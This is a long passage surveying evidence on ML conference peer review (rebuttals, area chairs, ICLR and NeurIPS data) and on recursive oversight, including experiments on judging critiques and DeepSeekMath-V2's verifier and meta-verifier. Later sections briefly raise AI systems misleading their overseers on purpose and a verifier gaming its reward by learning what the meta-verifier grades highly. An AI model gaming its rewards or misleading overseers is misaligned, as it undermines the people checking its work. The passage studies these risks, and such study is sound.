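Rebuttals were more likely to be followed by a higher score if they gave evidence and less likely if they were vague, as one would expect if reviewers were weighing arguments. But simply stating agreement or disagreement was linked to a higher score almost as strongly as giving evidence, and explaining the method in detail was linked to a lower chance of a higher score. Conceding a point may be a good reply, though, and authors may explain their method at length mainly when a reviewer has serious doubts about it. Most of these coefficients varied a lot when Kargaran and colleagues repeated the analysis on different splits of the data.

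The strength of the paper could also explain much of the pattern. When a reviewer misreads a sound paper, its authors can easily produce evidence, but when a paper is flawed, its authors may have only a vague defence to offer. Reviewers would then be raising the right papers' scores, as a conference wants, but a better-written rebuttal alone would not help a flawed paper. Kargaran and colleagues describe their results as correlations and make no causal claims.

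When reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised their scores, they had taken part in a discussion with the authors in 87% of cases, compared with 39% when the score stayed the same. The discussions were also longer when the score rose. This could happen if authors gradually cleared up misunderstandings, but also if they wore reviewers down.

At NeurIPS in 2025, some reviewers raised their scores only to end the exchange with authors. The program chairs blame fatigue, because authors now argue with reviewers more than they used to, but they don't say how common this was. Area chairs could find out what those reviewers really thought only if the reviewers told them privately, and some didn't.

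A conference's rules may affect how much scores change after the first reviews. At ICML 2020, authors could reply once to their reviews but couldn't join the later discussion, and the average score of the papers in the trial rose by only 0.01 from the first reviews to the end of the discussion. At ICLR in 2025, where authors and reviewers could go back and forth, the average rose by 0.37 on a longer scale. The two sets of papers were not comparable, since the ICML trial used only borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. If the difference is real, long exchanges may correct more mistakes than a single reply, or tired reviewers may concede more.

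None of these studies checked whether the objections reviewers dropped were false, or whether the ones they kept were true. A conference could find out by giving independent experts the full papers and plenty of time to rule on a sample of disputed objections about matters of fact, such as a step in a proof. If reviewers dropped the false objections and kept the true ones, the rebuttal would be working. If they dropped both at similar rates whenever authors argued long enough, the higher scores would reflect the authors' persistence.

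## Area chairs: deciding about papers from their reviews

After the discussion, the area chair turns several reviews and a rebuttal into one decision. Area chairs depart from what the average score would suggest on roughly one paper in seven, and these departures don't seem to make decisions more repeatable. A study that traced individual objections found that area chairs were much more likely to pass an objection on if several reviewers had raised it, but no more likely if it was correct.

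### What an area chair can add to an average

Suppose Reviewers A, B and C give the paper with the disputed proof a 6, a 3 and an 8. The average is 5.7, which may well be borderline. If the line in the supplementary material answers B's objection, the area chair should ignore B's score, which leaves an average of 7. If the proof has a gap and the paper depends on it, the area chair should reject the paper whatever A and C think. Averaging all three gives B's score a weight of one third, which is wrong in both cases.

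To do better than the average, the area chair has to work out whether B is right, using the reviews and rebuttal or the paper itself. Arous, Kennard and colleagues asked 27 ICLR area chairs how they handle such disagreements in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026). Eighteen relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and whose writers joined the discussion. Five relied on the reviewers whose expertise best matched the paper, and three used the authors' replies to judge the reviews. Detail and evidence are worth looking for, but length is a risky guide because padding alone raises a review's ratings.

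The area chairs also differed in whether they judged the paper themselves. Fourteen drew on their own seniority and tended to read papers and argue for promising ones. Others thought judging papers was the reviewers' job. They avoided reading papers or giving opinions, and decided by consensus and by which arguments they found most convincing. Some spent about ten minutes on a paper, while others spent between 45 minutes and several hours. Five worried about whether they should overrule reviewers. One area chair said, "There are times when I think all the reviewers are wrong", and wondered whether it was still their job to overrule the reviewers then.

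The interviews took place in 2023, and the 27 interviewees volunteered after Arous and colleagues emailed 540 people, so the proportions may not hold for area chairs in general. But the interviews show that some area chairs judge only the critiques, as a person would in recursive oversight, while others judge the work as well. The public record doesn't show which kind of area chair handled a paper.

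### How closely decisions follow scores

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a formula that predicts ICLR's decisions on 28,476 papers from 2017 to 2025, using the average of each paper's scores, their spread and the year. In 93% of random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the formula gives the accepted paper a higher predicted chance of acceptance. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a formula this good would still get about 14% of decisions wrong (a rough calculation that isn't in Huang's paper).

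An older count gives almost the same figure. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews* (2020) treated scores of 1 to 5 as votes to reject and 6 to 10 as votes to accept. The area chair's decision went against the majority on 14.8% of ICLR papers. Not all of these were overrides in the usual sense. For example, an area chair who rejects a paper with scores of 6, 6 and 1 goes against the majority but agrees with the average.

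The departures are concentrated in the middle of the scale, as the second column of this table shows. The table comes from *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and covers ICLR from 2021 to 2026. For each score, the other columns give the average acceptance rates of the five research topics with the highest rates and the five with the lowest.

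| Average score | All papers accepted | Five highest topics | Five lowest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

Many papers are in this middle range, where a small change in scores could flip the decision under a strict cut-off. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) simulated such a cut-off for ICLR 2026, accepting the papers with the highest average scores until it reached the conference's real acceptance rate. If one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper had moved their score by one step on the scale, the decision would have flipped for about 30% of papers. Area chairs could therefore improve many decisions, or make as many worse if they are careless.

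It is harder to tell whether a single serious objection often decides the outcome. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) found that among ICLR papers with an average score above 6, scores varied more for rejected papers than for accepted ones. They suggest that one strongly negative review can override otherwise high scores. Among papers with an average below 5, scores varied more for the accepted ones, which suggests that an area chair sometimes sides with a single enthusiastic reviewer.

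Part of the pattern among high-scoring papers may be arithmetic, because a paper can only have a very high average if its reviewers agree. In Huang's formula, which takes the average into account, an extra point of standard deviation in reviewers' scores hurts a paper only about as much as losing 0.04 points from its average. So area chairs don't systematically side with the harshest reviewer. They may still side with the harshest reviewer on some papers and the most generous on others, which would cancel out in a formula like this.

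Jung and colleagues also had a language model classify the tone of reviews of papers with average scores between 5 and 6. The conference accepted 35.4% of papers with mainly positive reviews, 32.6% of those with neutral reviews and 18.8% of those with negative ones. Area chairs may be responding to the substance of the criticism or just to its tone. Papers with negative reviews may also have had lower scores within that range. Reviewers' stated confidence was nearly the same for accepted papers, where it averaged 3.58, and rejected ones, where it averaged 3.61.

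### Influences from outside the reviews

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), an early analysis, reported strong evidence that authors' affiliations with well-known institutions influenced area chairs' decisions, even though ICLR hides authors' names. Affiliations shouldn't matter if area chairs depart from scores only because of what they find in the reviews or the paper.

The effect looks small in newer data. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose average scores were close to the point where acceptance was as likely as rejection. These made up 38% of the papers that received a decision. Among papers with the same scores, the acceptance rate was lower for those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 points in the other. Neither gap was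 distinguishable from chance in their strictest test. In 2026 the gap was 2.8 points and was distinguishable from chance in that test, but the year was atypical for anonymous review because a data leak had exposed many authors' names.

The gap was 3.4 points among papers already posted online under their authors' names and 0.2 points among the rest. This suggests that some area chairs recognised the authors and took their reputation as a sign of quality, but authors who post early may differ in other ways.

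Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If so, those authors' accepted papers should have been better than other accepted papers with the same scores. Instead, those authors' papers received slightly fewer citations. This doesn't prove the area chairs were fair, because famous institutions attract citations for reasons other than quality.

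Research topic may matter too, but the large differences in the table above exaggerate its effect. The highest and lowest topics are extremes picked from dozens, and the figures combine six years in which the score needed for acceptance changed. Among 2026 papers scoring about 5, topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles differed by 15 percentage points in acceptance rate. If every topic had 75 such papers and the same underlying acceptance rate of 30%, chance would produce a gap of about 14 points. This rough calculation isn't in the study, and Xu and colleagues do find a statistically significant effect when they test all topics together. They point out that the effect could be legitimate. Reviewers in some fields may score more harshly, and area chairs may correct for this, but the record doesn't show whether they do.

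### Whether area chairs make decisions more repeatable

The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the duplicated papers in 2021, and these papers can be used to test what area chairs add. If area chairs were good at recognising bad reviews and decisive objections, two area chairs' decisions on the same paper should match more often than two decisions based only on average review scores.

Beygelzimer and colleagues plot this comparison on a graph without stating the numbers, but the correlation between the two committees' average scores allows an estimate. Suppose the averages are normally distributed with the observed correlation of 0.586, and each committee simply accepts the 22.7% of papers with the highest averages. Both committees would then accept a paper with probability 0.116, and they would disagree on a share

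2 × (0.227 − 0.116) ≈ 22%

of papers. With the scores that reviewers gave before the rebuttal, which correlated at 0.575, the estimate is between 22% and 23%. The real decisions were therefore about as repeatable as a cut-off on the first scores, even though they also drew on a rebuttal, a discussion and the judgment of area chairs and senior area chairs.

The sampling error is about three points, so area chairs may have made decisions slightly more or less repeatable. Two opposite effects could also have canceled out. Area chairs make decisions more repeatable when they discover that an objection is false, because another area chair could discover the same thing, and less repeatable when they follow personal taste.

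Huang estimates how large the second effect could be. In a simulation of committees with four reviewers, two committees that followed a strict score rule disagreed on 21.9% of papers. When Huang treated everything the scores couldn't predict as random choices by area chairs, disagreement rose to 25.7%. This is close to the 26.6% observed in 2021, excluding withdrawn papers, so randomness among area chairs could explain why real committees were less consistent than the simulated ones. But much of the difference probably comes from the reviewers, because average scores correlated less strongly between the real committees (0.586) than between the simulated ones (0.669).

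Area chairs could be more accurate than a cut-off even if their decisions are equally repeatable. They may reject a few papers with serious errors that a cut-off would accept, and the effect on a sample of 882 papers would be too small to see. But if they regularly corrected mistaken scores, there should be fewer split decisions than with a cut-off.

### Which objections reach the decision

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how area chairs treat individual objections. The study used a language model to break the 2021 reviews and decision notes of 298 duplicated papers into separate points and match those that raised the same issue. In the notes that made at least one point, area chairs made four on average, while their reviewers had raised 18 issues.

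| Reviewers who raised the issue | Number of issues | Share that reached the area chair's note |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7,607 | 5.7% |
| Two | 783 | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 416 | 56.5% |

For 101 of the papers, the model also checked the points against the paper itself. It could label a criticism false only by quoting a passage that contradicted it. For example, one reviewer was surprised that a paper didn't mention an earlier work, which the published version discusses. The model could label a criticism correct only if the reviewer had said something was missing and a search failed to find it.

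By this test, an issue's correctness made no difference to whether it reached the area chair's note. About 5% of issues raised by a single reviewer did, whether the model labeled them correct, partly correct or false. For issues raised by several reviewers, the shares were between 30% and 41%, with no clear difference between correct and false ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that area chairs filter issues by consensus rather than truth.

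In these data, points that both committees raised were no more likely to be correct, and no less likely to be false, than points only one raised. If this is right, area chairs don't get closer to the truth by giving an objection extra weight because several reviewers share it. A shared objection may still be more important, which would be a good reason to mention it.

The conclusion about truth is less secure than it sounds, because the model checked the published version of each paper rather than the version the reviewers read. Of the criticisms it marked false, 89% depended on something being missing from the paper, and the authors may have added it later. They would be especially likely to add it if the area chair had asked for it in their note. The check would then mark a correct objection as false because the area chair had passed it on, which could hide a real tendency among area chairs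 to pick out true objections.

The check also couldn't confirm an objection like Reviewer B's, since no search can show that a step in a proof doesn't follow. And an area chair may leave a true objection out of the note because it is minor or because the authors have promised to fix the problem. The sample contains only accepted papers, so it leaves out most cases where an objection was decisive. The study does show that an objection raised by only one reviewer rarely appears in the area chair's explanation, even though such an objection may be the most important fact about a paper.

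### Area chairs who saw the other committee's reviews

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and discussion for papers on which the two had disagreed. This tested whether people change their minds when they read a second set of critiques. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

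Among the answers that took a side, 87% favoured the respondent's own committee. If every area chair had answered and one committee had been right about each of these papers, unbiased judges would have favoured their own committee about half the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions are hard to change once formed. A paper may also appeal to some people and not to others, in which case neither committee is wrong.

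The organisers received answers about only 99 of the 203 papers, and from both committees for only 18. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that those who replied may have been more diligent during the review and made better decisions, so the survey can't show how much of the loyalty was stubbornness. It does suggest that reading more critiques after a decision seldom changes an area chair's mind, even though some of these disagreements arose because one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed.

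The rule on fatal flaws forced a clearer choice because it let one committee's objection override the other's approval. This happened to four papers, including one that the other committee had chosen as a spotlight. For two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal.

These six papers are only 3% of the splits, so decisive errors can't explain most disagreement between committees. The true number of serious errors was probably higher, because a flaw counted only if a committee had noticed it and the authors could not easily fix it.

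### ICLR 2026: new area chairs and an interrupted discussion

A data leak at ICLR 2026 tested whether area chairs can decide from a written record they had not helped create. On 27 November 2025, during the discussion period, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviews, was exposing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 papers. The organisers heard of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders were harassing reviewers and offering them bribes.

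They froze the discussion and restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began. They also gave each paper a new area chair, whose identity had not leaked. The new area chairs read the original reviews and whatever the authors and reviewers had written since, and had to infer the decision each paper would have received if the discussion had continued normally. They could consult two colleagues about difficult papers, and had until 6 January to finish.

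ICLR reports, without giving figures, that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. The result does show that decisions were stable in the aggregate, since replacing the area chairs and cutting off the discussion did not greatly change the kinds of papers accepted.

The trend doesn't show that the new area chairs chose the same papers as the old ones would have. Suppose 1,000 papers have an average score of 5, and area chairs normally accept 300 of them. If the new area chairs had picked 300 at random, the trend would look the same, but only about 90 papers would be on both lists. Something like this happened in 2021, when the two NeurIPS committees accepted similar numbers of papers but agreed on only about half of them.

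Even identical decisions by the old and new area chairs wouldn't prove accuracy, because both could have believed the same mistaken reviews. To measure repeatability, ICLR would have needed the original area chairs' decisions on a sample of papers, made without seeing the new area chairs' decisions. It would also have needed experts to check the disputed objections in order to measure accuracy.

The new area chairs probably didn't just apply the old cut-off to the restored scores. In 2025, reviewers had raised their scores by an average of 0.37 points during rebuttal and discussion, and the reset removed any such increases in 2026. Xu and colleagues found that the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points from 2024 to 2026, depending on the research area. We would expect this if area chairs gave authors credit for good rebuttals that the scores no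 longer reflected. But ICLR also changed its scoring scale in 2026, and an area chair who needed to accept the usual share of papers would have had to lower the cut-off anyway.

### Overruling reviewers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS gives area chairs more explicit support when they disagree with reviewers. According to NeurIPS, many area chairs in 2025 argued for papers that they liked but reviewers didn't, and the program chairs often followed their recommendations. After the rebuttal, area chairs also found serious problems in some highly rated papers. The program chairs asked senior area chairs to discuss the evidence carefully with the area chairs, and the conference rejected a paper if its area chair and senior area chair agreed.

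A judge who relied on the reviews alone would have accepted these papers, because even skillful weighing of reviews can't reveal a flaw that none of them mentions. An area chair can find such a flaw by reading the paper.

The area chair's objection was a new critique, and the senior area chair had to judge it without a reply from the authors. NeurIPS says that allowing replies would have added weeks to the schedule. The safeguard matters because area chairs make mistakes too. In the 2021 data, Liu and colleagues' model classified as false 23% of the points area chairs added themselves and 16% of those they took from reviews. The difference could be due to chance, and both figures may be too high because the model checked the points against the published papers. But they give no reason to think that an area chair's own objections are more reliable than a reviewer's. NeurIPS doesn't say how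 many papers it rejected in this way, or whether anyone later checked the objections.

In 2026, NeurIPS moved part of the area chair's judgment to an earlier stage by setting aside 13 to 22 July for area chairs to write a first meta-review before authors replied. According to NeurIPS, the meta-review indicates whether the paper is heading for acceptance, heading for rejection unless the reviewers have badly misread it, or undecided. For undecided papers, the area chair lists the concerns that the authors must address, and the authors can ignore the rest. An area chair who finds a critical problem at this stage has to state it while the authors can still answer.

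The change could also make it harder for a lone reviewer to be heard. Reviewers see the area chair's note before their discussion ends, and they may defer to it, as reviewers in the Harvard grant competition moved towards what they believed were their colleagues' scores. If the area chair leaves a correct objection off the list, the authors have little reason to answer it and the other reviewers little reason to look into it.

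NeurIPS also introduced penalties for area chairs. Those who are late with their meta-reviews temporarily lose access to the reviews of their own papers. If an area chair writes meta-reviews of "demonstrably poor quality" despite guidance, or fails to engage with reviewers, the program chairs can reject that person's submissions or ban that person from future participation. Someone therefore has to judge the quality of meta-reviews, with the same risk of rewarding text that looks thorough over correct decisions.

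NeurIPS does not appear to have published results from the pilot. The early notes could be valuable to researchers because they record which objections an area chair considered critical before seeing the authors' answers. Researchers could compare them with the final meta-reviews to see which objections the area chairs dropped, then ask experts whether those were the false ones.

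## Exam questions: an experiment in which judging critiques was easier

The best direct evidence that critiques are easier to judge than the work comes from exam questions, not from conferences. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had people answer questions, criticise the answers and then judge the criticisms. Accuracy rose at each step, and people generally took no longer. But a simple vote would have produced most of the gain at the second step, so it is unclear how much judging critiques contributed.

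### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom labelled data for a living. They used five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, covering English reading, Chinese reading, high school mathematics, puzzles with figures, and general reasoning from China's civil service exam. They aimed for moderate difficulty, though few participants had passed the English test.

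For each question, two people separately chose an answer and explained their reasoning. Other people then each read both answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the next level, someone read the two original answers and two of these critiques, judged the critiques and also answered the question. For English and mathematics, Wen and colleagues added a third level, where someone compared two of the second-level judgments.

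Judges could reject both texts they were comparing and choose another answer. Nobody could look anything up. Wen and colleagues assigned people to levels at random, so the judges weren't more able than the people who answered the questions.

The instructions to participants include an example about a Chinese text on traditional crafts. The question is which option does not illustrate the value of handing these crafts down. One person chose option A, using ploughs and hoes. Another chose option B, making medical pottery, because the text mentions pottery only for eating and everyday living. In a good critique, the writer checks both claims against the text, confirms that medical pottery doesn't match it, and notes that the passage the first person quoted describes ploughs and hoes as bearing the mark of handicraft, which counts against option A.

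### Accuracy at each level

The first three columns of figures show how often people answered correctly at each level. The last two show how a vote would have done with the same total effort as one judgment of two critiques.

| | One answer | Critique of two answers | Judgment of two critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
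| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.6% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

In mathematics, people took an average of 14.6 minutes to answer a question, 14.6 to critique two answers and 15.5 to judge two critiques, although they had more to read each time. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 3.9 and then 4.0 on a five-point scale. In Chinese reading, the time fell from 17.8 minutes to answer a question to 10.3 to judge two critiques. Accuracy in judging critiques reached 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English.

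Wen and colleagues conclude that judging a critique can be easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique can likewise be easier than writing one. They suggest that a critique picks out the steps that matter, so the next judge can concentrate on them. Comparing two texts may also be easier than assessing one on its own.

### Whether the judges did better than a vote

Each judge sees everything that people at the lower levels wrote, and this extra information could raise accuracy even if critiques were no easier to judge than answers. Suppose three people each have a 66.3% chance of answering a mathematics question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least two of them are right is

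0.663³ + 3 × 0.663² × 0.337 ≈ 74%.

A critic could therefore reach 74% or somewhat more by solving the question alone and then siding with the majority of the three answers. The real critics reached 82.5%, so they probably also learned something from the explanations.

Wen and colleagues used two controls for this problem. One was a vote among all the answers a judge had seen, including those in the critiques. People who judged critiques beat this vote by 3 to 9 points. This is a weak test, because the vote gives the original answers as much weight as the better-informed critiques. The vote was less accurate than a single critique in all five subjects.

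The other control holds effort constant. Judging two critiques takes five pieces of work in total: two answers, two critiques and the judgment. For the same effort, five people could answer the question and vote, or three people could critique the same two answers and vote.

The second-level judgments beat the better of these votes by 0.2 points in English, 4.0 in mathematics, 1.6 on the figure puzzles and 1.0 on the civil service exam, and matched it in Chinese. The standard error of a score p on 64 questions is √(p(1 − p)/64), or 3.6 points for mathematics and 6.1 for English, so the gains are about one standard error or less. This comparison isn't in the original paper. Even the largest gain is fewer than three questions. None of the five differences is negative, so judging critiques may be slightly better than voting, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The third level's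 gains over voting, 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, are also within one standard error.

The results for the first level are stronger. A critique of two answers takes three pieces of work. Critics were right 75.7% of the time on average across the five subjects, about as often as a vote of five people's answers (75.8%).

Total effort may be the wrong thing to hold constant for recursive oversight, where AI systems would write the answers and critiques and only the human judge's time would be scarce. But a vote among AI systems needs no human judge, so a judge is useful only if they do better than the vote. A judge could be much more useful than a vote when the systems all make the same mistake or mislead on purpose. Wen and colleagues did not test this in their experiment with people, where those at the lower levels were trying to get the answer right.

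The experiment also compared judges only with vote counts, not with people who had read the same number of explanations. A better test of critiques would give some people four answers to read and others two answers and two critiques. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with human judges, with or without this comparison.

Some evidence from AI suggests that reading reasons works better than counting votes. *RTLC* (2026) describes a method in which a language model gives several verdicts on the same item, then reads them all, lists their strengths and weaknesses and writes a final verdict. The final verdict differed from the majority vote on 24 items and was right on 18 of those. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

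### People judging a language model's critiques

Wen and colleagues next had people judge texts by two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. They chose harder mathematics and English questions on which the models did better than the participants. Participants compared two of a model's answers, two of its critiques or two of its critiques of critiques.

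People who compared the model's answers did much better than people working alone, and slightly better than the model. When they compared its critiques instead, accuracy in mathematics rose from 53.1% to 56.3% with the smaller model and from 68.8% to 70.3% with the larger one. In English, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.2% with the smaller model.

At the third level, accuracy fell in the same three of the four settings, to 54.7%, 65.6% and 64.1%. If each set had 64 questions, as the scores imply, these are falls of one, three and two questions. They count against the claim that each level is easier than the last, but are too small to show that a third level does harm.

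People working with a model can also outperform it without judging its reasoning. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people with a language model's help answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people were most often right when they hadn't discussed the question with the model, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew themselves and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

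This strategy could also explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Working alone, they will answer a share k + (1 − k)/4 correctly. In mathematics, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time, so k is 25%. The larger model's answers were 63.3% accurate, so a person who copied them on the other 75% of questions would have an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.633, or about 72%. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each setting.

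| | People alone | Model alone | People comparing the model's answers | Answer if you know, otherwise copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 60% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 72% |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 58% |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 70% |

In three of the four settings, this strategy would have beaten the real judges. Neither study includes this calculation, and it probably overstates the strategy's accuracy. The questions people know are likely to be easier for the model too, so the model would be less accurate on the questions where people copy its answer. Still, people could have achieved these results without being able to tell good reasoning from bad. On questions that are too hard for the human judge, the strategy amounts to accepting the model's answer, so it offers no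 protection against the model's mistakes.

In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues found no benefit from two simple kinds of help. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while able to chat with a language model, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both options. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, the others 69%, and the model alone 75%. They stress that these results concern only simple methods, and they did not test critiques of critiques.

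The main experiment, with 106 people, casts doubt on whether higher confidence means that judging has become easier. Participants read GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and then checked them online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The rising confidence that Wen and colleagues report could likewise come partly from reading several texts that support the same answer. When people judged the smaller model's work in English, for example, their confidence rose very slightly at the third level while their accuracy fell.

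### Models judging their own critiques

Critiques helped very little when language models did all the work. Wen and colleagues had several models answer questions from five standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, then critique their own answers at up to three levels. In most cases the critiques were no more accurate than the original answers.

Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was one of the better models, and its accuracy improved from level to level. The gains came from choosing correctly when one of the two answers it was comparing was right and the other wrong. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only about 1% of the time. At a conference, a judge like this could help settle a disagreement between reviewers, but it would be of little use if they had all missed the gap in a proof.

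These are general-purpose models from 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically to check critiques. People may also be better than Qwen2.5 at rejecting both answers when both are wrong. The instructions told participants they could reject both, whereas in a later experiment Wen and colleagues had the models pick one of the two texts.

That experiment, which they added in a revised version of the paper, tested whether critiques help a weak model supervise a strong one. A supervised model answered mathematics problems and critiqued its own answers, and a second model, the critic, made the final judgment. Wen and colleagues used these judgments to train a third model to score answers. They then had it choose the best of several new answers from the supervised model, and measured

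performance recovered = accuracy of the chosen answers / share of problems with at least one correct answer.

For example, if the supervised model produced at least one correct answer for 80% of the problems and the scoring model chose a correct answer for 60%, the scoring model recovered 75% of the possible performance.

The critic had 7 billion parameters. When it supervised a larger model, its judgments were generally more useful if that model had first critiqued its own work. When the critic was the stronger model, it did better by judging the answers directly. Wen and colleagues suggest that a weak model's critiques can mislead a stronger judge.

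This is better evidence for recursive oversight than the models' attempts to judge themselves, because people would be the weaker party when supervising advanced AI. It also suggests that critiques aren't easier to judge in general. Whether they help depends on how good the critic is compared with the judge.

The result may not carry over to area chairs, who are often at least as experienced as the reviewers. An area chair who can follow a proof might do better to read it than to weigh three reviewers' opinions of it. But reviewers often know more than the area chair about a paper's topic, and in those cases their critiques could help as the stronger models' critiques did.

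### Why conferences can give a different result

Wen and colleagues measured whether people answered exam questions correctly, not whether they could tell good critiques from bad ones. A judge who ignored both critiques and solved the problem would count as a success. Evaluators at NeurIPS 2022 rated the quality of reviews without an answer key, and they disagreed on 28% to 32% of comparisons between reviews. Critiques could help people reach the right answer even if people disagree about which critiques are good.

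An exam question also has exactly one correct option, so finding the right answer rules out all the others. In one of the model critiques for the instructions' example about traditional crafts, the critic accepts that medical pottery is the answer, remarks that the mismatch is probably a trap set by the examiners, and concludes that the other person's choice must be wrong. A reviewer can't reason this way about a paper, because a proof may have a gap whether or not the experiments are also flawed, and because no one has planted clues in the paper.

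Most of what reviewers judge can't be checked against an answer key. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took ten criteria from 13 sets of review guidelines and asked whether each has a reliable right answer when a conference makes its decision. They found such an answer for only one, whether a paper reports everything it should. For five others, including technical correctness and reproducibility, they consider the available evidence limited. For novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue, they think there is no reliable answer at that stage.

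The classification is debatable, since a conference can sometimes establish beyond doubt that a proof is wrong, and an earlier paper with the same result can settle whether a new one is novel. But the classification helps to explain why an experiment on exam questions could find large gains in accuracy while evaluators of real reviews agreed with each other no more than reviewers of papers did. The exam results are most relevant to narrow factual objections, such as whether an algorithm draws two quantities from the same batch of data.

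The format of the judgments differed too. Wen and colleagues showed people two texts side by side and asked for one answer, while the NeurIPS evaluators scored each review separately on a seven-point scale. Side-by-side comparison removes differences in leniency and draws attention to where two critics disagree. That helps if one of them is right, but it may distract from a problem that neither mentions.

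Wang and colleagues also give an example from peer review. Four people judged an AI system's critique of a paper submitted to ICLR 2025, and all four found this easier than writing a full review. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, this is only an anecdote. The closer agreement could mean that the critique helped them see the paper's real merits, or just that all four had read the same critique, while the original reviewers had each formed their own view.

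## AI models as judges of critiques

Researchers trained one AI model to check the faults that another reported in mathematical proofs. The model reporting faults then reported fewer nonexistent ones, but it became no better at scoring the proofs. In peer review, AI models agree with experts about individual criticisms roughly as often as experts agree with each other, but a judge who approved every criticism would also agree with experts about that often.

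### Training a model to check reported faults

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) describes language models trained to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, which caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, so someone still had to check its reports.

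The Chinese company DeepSeek has since trained a model to do this checking for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how they first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If they gave a proof a score of s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier received a reward of

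1 − |s′ − s|

as long as it used the required format.

This rewards a correct score even when the reasons for it are wrong. Suppose a proof misapplies a theorem in its last step, so experts give it a 0. The verifier misses that error but wrongly flags an earlier step, which replaces E[XY] with E[X]E[Y] after the proof has shown that X and Y are independent. The verifier gives the proof a 0 because of that earlier step and still receives the full reward.

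To prevent this, experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They then trained the verifier further with the reward

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where m is the meta-verifier's grade. In the example, a good meta-verifier would give the analysis a 0, and the verifier would receive nothing.

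The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs that Shao and colleagues had set aside for testing, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. This suggests that the verifier reported far fewer faults that didn't exist. But the meta-verifier that assigned these grades had also supplied the reward for training the verifier, so the verifier may partly have learned which analyses the meta-verifier grades highly. Shao and colleagues don't report experts' grades for the improved analyses.

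The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports, so it doesn't catch the ones the verifier misses. If the verifier misses the bad last step and gives the proof a 1, it loses its reward only because experts have already scored the proof.

This matters more once experts no longer score the proofs. Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, and as that model improved, its errors became harder to spot. The verifier then needed new examples to learn from, which the system eventually labelled by itself:

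1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
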